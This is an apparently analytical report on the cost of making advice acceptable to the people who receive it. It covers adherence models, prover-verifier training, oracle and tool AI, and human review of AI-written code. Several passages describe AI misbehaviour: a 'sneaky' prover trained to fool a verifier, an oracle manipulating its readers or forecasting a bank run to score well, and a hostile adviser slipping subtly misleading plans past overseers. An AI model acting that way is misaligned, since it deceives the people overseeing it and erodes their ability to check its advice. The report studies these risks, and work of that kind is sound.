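| Does this rule have an exception? | Test the exception supplied | Their own arithmetic | The adviser says that none exists |
| Is this theorem true? | Run a proof checker | The checker, and whoever read the formal statement | The theorem proved is not the one needed |
| How much will this product sell next week? | Compare past forecasts with sales | That the future resembles the past | New products and rare events |
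| Should the city send a new letter? | Run a randomized trial | That other residents will respond alike | Small effects and delayed harm |
| Does this patient need surgery? | Ask a doctor who uses different evidence | That the two doctors' errors differ | An unusual case fools both |
| Should the country raise its pension age? | Check the parts separately and hear opposing experts | Assumptions about the distant future | Results take decades, with nothing to compare them to |

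Even in the last row, a recipient can take less on trust by having an independent accountant redo the budget arithmetic and a statistician rerun the analysis of past reforms. She can then ask how wrong the remaining assumptions would have to be to change the recommendation. Suppose a reform costs £10 billion and brings in £1 billion for every percentage point it adds to employment among people over 60. Her adviser predicts a rise of 20 points, which she cannot check. But the reform pays for itself if the rise is more than 10 points, so she can accept the advice even if she thinks the prediction may be a third too high.

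## What it costs to make advice acceptable

The minister in that example can accept the reform only after someone has paid an accountant and a statistician to check parts of it. Her adviser could avoid the expense by proposing a milder reform that she would accept at once, or by proposing the full reform without the checks and risking a refusal. Each option loses some of the value of the best plan.

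The legibility cost is the value of the best recommendation if the recipient carried it out, minus the most that an adviser can achieve through a recipient who may refuse. For each recommendation *r*, write *V*(*r*) for its value if carried out, *q*(*r*) for the chance that the recipient accepts it, and *c*(*r*) for the cost of explaining it. Write *V*₀ for the value of what the recipient would do without advice. The adviser picks the *r* that maximizes

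*q*(*r*)*V*(*r*) + (1 − *q*(*r*))*V*₀ − *c*(*r*).

Suppose a hospital's current staff rota is worth 60 points and a consultant has designed one worth 90. If she presents it without explanation, the staff would accept it 40% of the time. She also has a simpler rota worth 80 points, which they would accept 80% of the time. Explaining the 90-point rota would subtract 3 points but raise its acceptance rate to 70%.

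| Recommendation | Expected value | Lost by weakening the plan | Lost to refusals | Cost of explaining | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rota | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Simpler rota | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Best rota, explained | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 − 3 = 78 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The consultant's best option is to explain the best rota, so the legibility cost is 12. If the explanation cost more than 5 points, offering the simpler rota would be better. The simpler rota improves on the current one by 20 points, compared with 30 for the best rota, so it beats the unexplained best rota only if the staff accept it at least one and a half times as often.

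This calculation shows where value is lost, but it doesn't explain why people refuse or predict how often they will. It also assumes that the staff refuse at random. If they refuse mainly when they know of a better arrangement, worth 95, the unexplained rota yields 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 95, or 93. That is more than the 90 the hospital would get if the staff always obeyed, so the "cost" is negative.

The adviser may also be wrong about which rota is best. If the recommended rota is really worth 50, explaining it lowers the expected value from 56 to 50, because more people accept a bad plan and the explanation still subtracts 3 points. In this calculation, an explanation that persuades people without informing them raises the expected value only if the adviser is right.

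Experiments usually give only an upper limit on the accuracy lost in making advice acceptable. In the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. The loss on those cases was at most 16 points, since better training or better presentation of the model's answers might have raised the physicians' score.

Designers often leave out *q*. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that work on algorithms that assist people often focuses on predicting outcomes without modeling how the algorithm affects the person's decision.

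### When following most of the advice is worse than following none

In the formula, a recipient who refuses gets *V*₀, so refusal does no harm. That is reasonable for a single decision, but people can refuse at every step of a long plan, and following only part of it can leave them worse off than never starting.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who faces a series of decisions and already has a habitual way of making them, the old policy. An algorithm recommends a new policy. The adherence level is the probability, at each step, that the person follows the recommendation instead of the old policy.

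The example has five states. The person starts in State 1, moves to State 2 or 3, then moves to State 4 or 5 and stays there. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, State 4 gives a reward of 1 in every period, and the other states give none. The old policy goes from State 1 to 3 to 4, while the new policy goes from State 1 to 2 to 4 and so adds the 0.1 reward.

The danger comes from choices that neither policy normally reaches. Someone on the old policy never visits State 2, but if they ended up there, habit would take them to State 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare State 2 to a new treatment a doctor is not used to prescribing. The new policy has a similar flaw, since it would send anyone in State 3 to State 5.

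The discount factor in the example is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much as the same reward one period earlier. The old policy then earns 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.50. The new one earns 0.05 more, or 0.55, if the person always follows it. With 90% adherence there are four possibilities:

| First step | Second step | Route | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | Follows the advice | 1, 2, 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
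| Follows the advice | Reverts to habit | 1, 2, 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Reverts to habit | Follows the advice | 1, 3, 5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Reverts to habit | Reverts to habit | 1, 3, 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.455, which is less than the person would have earned by ignoring the advice completely. Either policy leads safely to State 4, but a person who switches between them ends up in State 5.

The algorithm's designers could easily prevent half of these failures by having it recommend State 4 to anyone in State 3. This change does no harm if everyone follows the advice, and it helps if they don't. With it, 90% adherence yields 0.50, the same as the old policy. The other half of the failures come from people who reach State 2 and revert to habit, and preventing those requires keeping people out of State 2. The next table compares the original recommendations with the best ones for each adherence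 level.

| Adherence level | Original recommendations | Best recommendations for that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When adherence is below 90%, the best advice is to continue as before. The legibility cost is then 0.05, the entire gain available from the new policy.

The possible loss grows as future rewards are given more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the old policy earns 98.0 and the new one 98.1, but 90% adherence to the original recommendations earns only about 80.5, which is 17.5 less than the old policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level between 0 and 100%, the loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem.

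One remedy is to solve a modified problem, in which each recommendation takes effect with a probability equal to the adherence level and the old policy takes effect otherwise. Standard methods can solve it as efficiently as the original. The resulting advice never does worse than the old policy, because the adviser can always recommend the old policy.

For many decisions, the best advice is the same however often people follow it. If patients arrive independently and the treatment of one doesn't affect the next, a doctor who follows nine in ten good recommendations at random gets nine-tenths of the benefit. This assumes that people follow all recommendations equally often. If they are more likely to follow advice close to their habits, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow for in an extension of the model, the adviser again faces the consultant's trade-off.

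The loss from ignoring imperfect adherence also depends on the recipient's habits. In a simulation of machine maintenance, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared advice designed for perfect adherence with the best advice for each actual adherence level. If the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, ignoring adherence reduced the return by up to 13.34% of what was achievable, but there was no loss when adherence was at least 88%. With more sensible habits, the largest loss was 4.01%. These are stylized problems with invented rewards, so they show that the effect can matter but not how large it is in a real factory or hospital.

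Adherence of 90% would be high compared with the field studies, such as the one in which car parts merchants overrode most recommendations. Adherence is also hard to measure when the advice matches what someone would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an adviser who knows only the range of possible adherence levels, and wants to guard against the worst case, should plan for the lowest.

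Partial adherence can also help. Suppose State 5 gives a reward of 2 in every period instead of nothing. The person's habit in State 2 and the algorithm's advice in State 3 are then both good choices, and someone who follows the advice half the time gets 0.775, more than from either policy alone. This can happen only because neither policy is the best one available, since departing at random from the best possible policy can never improve the result.

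### Advice designed for the person who will use it

One way to reduce the loss is to predict where people will depart from the advice and change the advice there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, did this in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm there tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

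Some of the workers' changes were improvements. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it prescribed. In other cases they switched to a larger box, perhaps because fitting everything into the prescribed one was difficult or took too much effort.

Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the original algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the program picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

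In theory, the new instructions are worse because a looser fit wastes space. They probably waste space even on packages that needed no change, since workers using the original algorithm did not move about 70% of the targeted packages to a larger box. An adviser who weakens a recommendation in advance gives up some of its value every time, even when the recipient would have accepted the stronger version. The method is therefore most useful when the adviser can predict rejection well and the weaker advice is nearly as valuable, conditions that are more plausible for packing boxes than for surgery.

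Another approach is to give people only the part of a complicated strategy that they can use. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game in which online participants managed a virtual kitchen. Participants made a series of decisions to complete orders as quickly as possible, with either a full or reduced staff. An algorithm compared their decisions with those of the best strategy and produced a single short tip.

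According to *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the work, the algorithm picks the tip that best closes the gap between what people do and what the best strategy does, giving more weight to decisions with large consequences. Suppose players lose 10 seconds to one mistake in 60% of games and 60 seconds to another in 20% of games. A tip that eliminates the common mistake saves an average of 6 seconds per game. A tip that eliminates the rarer one saves 12, so it is better even though it is irrelevant to most games.

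Players who received the algorithm's tip did better than those who received no tip, a tip from experienced players, or a tip from a simpler algorithm. A single tip can't reproduce the whole strategy, so some value is lost even if everyone follows it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that such work assumes people will follow advice perfectly once it is simple enough. They think designers should allow for people who ignore even a simple tip.

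In chess, researchers can measure how much skill an adviser gives up and what it gains through its partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built engines to play alongside a much weaker partner. The partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, in this case those in roughly the bottom fifth on the website Lichess. They compared their engines with Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero and far stronger than any human.

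They used two team formats. In the first, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the two can't consult. In the second, known as Hand and Brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which one to move and where.

Hamade and colleagues tried three ways of building a strong partner. The first added a search of future positions to Maia. The second used models of the other players to simulate the next two moves and chose whatever gave its team the best chance of winning. The third trained Leela further on games in the team formats.

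All three engines beat Leela when each side had Maia as its weak partner. In the coin-toss format, the engine that simulated two moves ahead won 66.5% of the points, counting a draw as half. In ordinary chess against Leela, it won only 14%, and the engine built from Maia won 0.5%. Maia did poorly when it took the strong partner's place, so the engines' weakness alone doesn't explain their success.

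In the coin-toss games, the simulating engine's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 points each, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. The engine gave up 0.21 points per move on its own moves and gained 0.84 per move on its partner's.

The engines gained some of that advantage by helping their partner and some by setting traps that the weak player on the other team fell into. Such traps have no equivalent when an adviser helps a patient or a minister. In Hand and Brain, which is closer to advising, the most successful engine won about 60% of the points even though its choices made its partner's moves slightly worse. Only the engine that simulated its partner's replies improved that partner's moves, by about 0.3 points each. The weak partner couldn't refuse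 in either format, so these experiments show what happens when someone has to follow up on a plan they don't understand, not how often they would reject it.

An adviser of this kind also needs a model that fits the person it advises. Hamade and colleagues paired the simulating engine with 23 programs that each imitated a particular human player. The engine used a general model of players with similar ratings instead of a model of each individual. Its median share of the points fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela when paired with 18 of the 23. Engines designed for Maia lost when their partner was a program of about Maia's strength but with a very different style. No humans took part in any of these games.

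### Training a model to give answers that others can check

The chess engines had to choose moves that a weaker player could build on. A language model can instead give answers that a weaker reader can check, but training it to do so may make them less accurate. The measured loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. The legibility cost is broader and also includes refusals and the effort of explaining.

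Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem with school mathematics questions in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the model's early solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate with the later ones.

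Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A smaller one, the verifier, gives each solution a score for how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training goes as follows:

1. The researchers divide a set of questions with known answers into two halves, one for each model.
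2. They train the verifier on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of two roles at random each time. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
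4. They add the prover's new solutions to the mixture, restart both models from their original state, and repeat.

The sneaky role is necessary because a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, much as models trained on human approval have learned to exploit people's. Sneaky solutions expose those weaknesses, and the next verifier learns to catch such solutions. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

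The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Shrinking the verifier by another factor of ten made training unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to check. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other training settings would have fixed these problems.

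Although no people took part in the training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work from later training rounds more accurately and quickly. By the end of training, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

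*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80%, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the recipient does after rejecting an answer. Suppose people can check the legible model's answers perfectly, can't check the other model's at all, and can solve a share *h* of the questions themselves. If their errors are independent of the model's, using the legible model gives an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.40*h*, while accepting every answer from the other model gives 0.80. The legible model is therefore better for anyone who can solve more than half of the questions alone. If people make mistakes when checking, they need to solve a larger share than that.

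For someone who can't solve any of the questions, the better model depends on how harmful mistakes are. The legible model gives them 60 right answers in 100 and lets them discard the rest. The other gives them 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones that they can't identify. If a right answer is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one does harm *H*, the legible model is better when 0.60 exceeds 0.80 − 0.20*H*, or when *H* is greater than 1. A nurse calculating a dose might therefore prefer the legible model, even though a student checking homework might prefer the more accurate one.

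A similar tension appears in models that nobody trained for legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They showed successively longer portions of each chain to two small models and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the small models (a correlation of −0.39), and differences in length did not explain this.

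The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly but ranked 11th of the 12 for usefulness. The correlation is weak, though, and an accurate model can also be useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, was joint third for accuracy and first for usefulness. But its reasoning was long and repetitive, so it would take a person more time and effort to read. The readers in this study were small language models, and what helps them may differ from what helps people.

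### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to work out an answer and to explain it. Language models often reach an answer by writing out intermediate steps. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the verifier judged the steps the prover wrote while working out the answer, so pressure to write clearly could interfere with finding it. They acknowledged that their measure of the trade-off might therefore be too pessimistic, and suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers.

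Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that convinced a smaller verifier, while keeping the final answer. They also trained the translator in a sneaky role, in which it saw the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

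| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

The last two rows differ by about one question. By this measure the legibility tax almost disappeared, whereas under ordinary prover-verifier training it was nearly 35 percentage points. Some of those 35 points may instead be due to the fact, which Kim and Lee note, that the prover in their ordinary version could not reason privately before it wrote its proof.

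The equal accuracy is also not very surprising. Training rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, and it did so on 99.8% of test questions, so the combined system could hardly be much less accurate than the solver. It is less clear whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better organized, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But they did not test whether people could judge the solutions more accurately.

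The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters in the solver and translator and 1.5 billion in the verifier. The questions were again school mathematics, which has known answers for training and short solutions that a reader can follow line by line. A translator can't supply a short check where none exists, and none may exist when an adviser correctly reports that a large 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. For long-range policy, researchers would also lack the known answers that both methods need to train a verifier.

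## What an advisory-only AI would have to pay

Some AI safety researchers propose powerful AI systems that can recommend or answer but cannot act, so that bad advice does no harm unless a person carries it out. Such an advisory-only AI would face the legibility problem on every decision, because its good advice would also have no effect until someone accepted it.

### Oracles, tools and scientists

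In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine an "Oracle AI", which can affect the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they conclude that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act. An oracle could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discuss physical security and users' psychological weaknesses.

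In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to picturing such a system as a dangerous agent locked in a box. The Singularity Institute was a charity that worked on giving AI safe goals. The passage, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposes a "tool AI" modeled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The program gains nothing by tricking the driver, who can ask for a different route or ignore the one suggested. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some goal, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool only explains it to the user.

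*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that doesn't choose actions. One part suggests theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) gives the example of asking whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. The official who asks still has to think of the policy and decide whether lower emissions are worth the policy's drawbacks. This makes the Scientist AI less useful to her than a tool AI that recommends a policy, but also gives it less influence over her choice.

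Yoshua Bengio now leads this work at the nonprofit LawZero. Its researchers want to train the predictor to treat most text as evidence of what someone said, not as fact. They also rule out any training signal that depends on what happens in the world after the predictor gives an answer. They argue that without such a signal, nothing in training would favor a system that uses its answers to steer people.

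Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the risk that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Training scores predictors by how far their answers are from what the evidence supports. If predictors were picked at random, without training, *R* is the largest share that would be dangerous at any given score. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the risk of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

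Those values are invented. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and *C* to be modest because training never rewards harm. These expectations rest on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor.

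### When nobody can check the plan

Having a person decide whether to act on an AI's output is a good safeguard if that person can recognize a bad plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this safeguard fails for the most important plans, because any plan powerful enough to end the danger from AI would be too complex for people to check before they use it.

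In an earlier reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Scientists who can't work out how the protein will fold can't confirm the AI's explanation either. The example is weaker than the argument, because scientists could make the protein and test it on cells, but there is no comparable test for a plan to stop every country from building dangerous AI.

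An explanation may mislead even if nobody intends it to. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Armstrong's point that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that matters to people. Designers could reward the AI for explanations that lead users to good outcomes, but a false explanation might do that just as well as a true one.

LawZero's approach partly addresses this problem by checking the adviser instead of the advice. Specialists could examine the training method once, and their findings would apply to every later answer. A minister would still have to trust those specialists, but she could choose ones who have no stake in her decision.

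### Answers that nobody chose for their effects

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that following advice blindly is less dangerous if the adviser didn't choose it for its effects. Suppose 10,000 plans look equally good to a minister who follows her adviser blindly, and ten of the plans would be disastrous. An adviser whose mistakes have nothing to do with their consequences would lead her to a disastrous plan about 0.1% of the time, while one that wanted a disaster would do so every time.

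This reply works better for a predictor than for Karnofsky's tool. A tool AI searches for the action that best achieves some goal, so it does choose plans for their effects, even if it explains them honestly. If the user has described the goal badly, the search may favor plans that exploit the mistake.

Even an AI that only makes predictions can influence the world through them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that predicts share prices will rise, so people buy and prices do rise. It could equally have predicted a fall, which would also have come true because people would have sold.

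An oracle that optimizes for accuracy might choose a forecast that leads to a worse outcome. Suppose that if it forecasts a 10% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it forecasts 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. An oracle that took its own influence into account would therefore forecast 99% and cause a bank run.

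Rubi and Johannes conclude that the safest oracle would ignore the effects of its predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knew how to train one. LawZero's training method is an attempt to train such an oracle. During training, the predictor answers questions such as "If you were to forecast 99%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Separate software then decides which forecast to publish, using rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, it could publish the 10% forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

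### Who really decides

A reader of Karnofsky's argument joked about a tool AI whose whole report is an invitation to press Enter for world peace. A user who presses Enter makes the decision only formally.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss investigates a decision with probability *E* and then picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. Otherwise she approves whatever her subordinate proposes. The subordinate finds a worthwhile project with probability *F*, and on average it gives her a share *α* of *B*. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, she expects

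*EB* + (1 − *E*)*FαB*.

Investigating a decision is therefore worth *B*(1 − *Fα*) to her. If *B* is 100, *F* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8, the value is 28. With an excellent AI adviser, for which *F* is 0.99 and *α* is 0.95, it is about 6. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to 10 on the same scale, she'll stop investigating when she has the excellent adviser, and real authority will pass to the AI without any change in the rules.

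A recipient who always accepts the AI's advice has in practice delegated the decision and keeps only a veto. The veto still has some value if she can recognize a terrible proposal, or if she later learns something that makes her stop trusting the AI. But it gives her little protection from subtly bad advice.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision also makes subordinates put less effort into finding good projects, because the boss is likely to overrule them. An AI would not necessarily respond that way, so this is a weaker reason to leave an AI unsupervised than to leave an employee unsupervised.

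### Competition from systems that act

Gwern argues that advisory AI will lose out to AI that acts, partly because people are slow. If a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review, removing the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI then does the work 100 times faster, the work takes 0.09 hours, and the review accounts for nearly all of the 1.09-hour total. Removing the review now makes the whole job about 12 times faster. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer.

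The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. According to Gwern, chess grandmasters who played with computer help at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mainly chose among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings in advance.

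Gwern's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can run experiments and choose which data to learn from, and it can always decline to act when acting wouldn't help. This assumes the agent learns when to hold back. The argument is also about ability, so it doesn't show that an agent would be as safe as a tool.

Another short argument, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that the AI is one of its user's most valuable resources, so if someone asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI act.

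The market seems to be moving toward agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". The 2025 Scientist AI proposal holds that only global coordination can end such a race, and that countries may agree more easily if safer systems already provide many of the benefits. Karnofsky argued that someone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would probably also ignore advice about safe goals, so the remedy is security measures to stop them.

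LawZero also suggests using the predictor to supervise agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the system could block the patch if the risk were too high. This avoids waiting for human approval, but the combined system is no longer advisory-only, because some actions go ahead without it. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions, which its safety proof doesn't cover.

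### From writing code to reviewing it

This change has gone far at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now submits 3,000 that an AI wrote, and can read 300 lines an hour. Reading them all would take ten hours, longer than a normal working day. The more code AI produces for each engineer, the less time the engineer has to examine each change. Engineers keep formal authority over what enters the company's software, but they can have real authority only over the parts they still examine or direct closely.

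Code is a relatively favorable case, since automated tests catch many mistakes and engineers can often undo a bad change. A security flaw is harder to catch because the program may work normally until someone exploits it. Suppose one change in 200 contains such a flaw, and engineers examine one change in 20 closely enough to find it. Out of every 4,000 changes, 20 have a flaw on average, and the engineers find one of them.

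Research is harder to review than code, because no quick test shows whether an AI chose the right thing to try next.

### Three kinds of decision

The size of the legibility cost, and who bears it, depends on the decision. It is smallest when people can check the answer. Suppose an AI finds a delivery schedule that costs £10,000 less than the current one. In an hour, a clerk can add up the costs and confirm that every parcel arrives on time. The company pays for the clerk's hour and accepts a short delay, and it has little reason to refuse the schedule or ask for a weaker one.

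The company would get weaker advice if it accepted only answers that the clerk could check. An AI might know that reorganizing the business would save £50,000 but have no short way to show it. The legibility cost would then be about £40,000 plus the clerk's hour, even though the clerk approved everything the AI was allowed to propose.

When decisions are repeated and the recipient gets feedback, most of the loss comes from advice refused early on. Suppose an AI recommends a stock order to a shop manager every day, and each order she accepts earns £100 more than her own choice would. She accepts 40% of the orders for the first 43 days and 95% after that. Forty-three is roughly the number of forecasts needed, earlier in this report, to tell a good forecaster from a middling one. The early refusals cost her 43 × 0.6 × £100, or £2,580. Later refusals cost her an average of only £5 a day.

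Once the manager trusts the AI, she examines fewer orders, may lose the skill to judge them, and is less prepared for a day when the AI fails. Sales figures will reveal ordinary mistakes, but she can't use them to foresee a failure that has never happened before.

A single high-stakes policy choice is the most expensive case because the government can neither test the plan nor learn from earlier attempts. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points if it is sound, but costs 1,000 if it is a trap, whether through error or hostility. Refusing it is worth nothing. The government has four options:

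- It can consider the plan without further checks and accept it with a 20% probability.
- It can ask for a plan half as large, with half the benefit and half the possible harm, and accept that with a 60% probability.
- It can spend a year and 5 points on checks. The delay lowers the value of a sound plan to 70, and the government accepts 70% of sound plans and 7% of traps.
- It can accept whatever the AI recommends.

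| Option | Main price | No chance of a trap | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider without checks | Refusals | 20 | 9 | −2 |
| Ask for a smaller plan | Weaker advice | 30 | 13.5 | −3 |
| Check for a year | Delay | 44 | 38 | 32 |
| Accept everything | Blind trust | 100 | 45 | −10 |

If the AI is certain to be sound, a government that insists on checks gives up 56 of the 100 points. The checks protect it against traps, and that protection outweighs the loss once the chance of a trap exceeds about 5.7%. The probabilities are invented, but no government could measure the chance of a trap, because it has no series of similar decisions to learn from. A sound safety case for the adviser would therefore be very valuable, even if it didn't help explain the plan.

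### Advisers for people in power

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that AI advice can help with one such choice. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. He argues that if governments and the public had advisers with reliable ways of finding the truth, those advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was really dangerous. Rival governments might also find it easier to agree to stop if everyone could trust one another's advisers.

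Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the answer into the advisers, because that would destroy the trust they depend on. He also lists reasons for doubt. Advisers might flatter their users, and the companies that build them have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks. It may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise, or to build trustworthy advisers before more powerful AI arrives.

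If all governments' advisers reason the same way, their agreement makes coordination easier but adds little evidence that they are right. Governments could keep some of the coordination benefit by using advisers from different developers and having each one examine the others' reasoning.

To start building trust earlier, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggests showing AI companies and governments what AI advisers can do before the most important decisions have to be made. People may also be more willing to support a method of finding the truth before they know its results, because results that contradict their views give them a reason to reject it. In the policy example, an early commitment to such a method could reduce refusals, but it would also make the government more likely to accept a trap.

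Finnveden proposes testing whether people can tell when an AI is misleading them. Researchers would use forecasts that can be checked fairly soon. One group would try to make the AI's advice as accurate as possible, and another would try to make it subtly misleading. If people who received the misleading advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, governments should assume that a hostile AI could also mislead them about the distant future. The test would give governments some evidence of how well their own judgment protects them, though it wouldn't verify any particular piece of long-range advice.

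### Prices set by law

Some laws already impose extra requirements on developers when people can't check their software's advice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates many kinds of medical software as devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, however well it explains its conclusions.

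Suppose a company has an accurate model whose reasons a doctor can't review. The company can either meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which may mean delay, or offer a simpler, less accurate model. Under FDA guidance revised in January 2026, software for urgent decisions also generally doesn't qualify for the exemption from those requirements, because the doctor may have no chance to review its reasons before acting.

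The American exemption depends on whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether they do so or do it well. The health workers in Kano, for example, could review the language model's comments but rarely managed to sort the good ones from the bad.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that help employers choose staff or lenders judge borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and override or stop them. The Act doesn't require overseers to be able to verify each recommendation, so it protects their formal authority more securely than their real authority.

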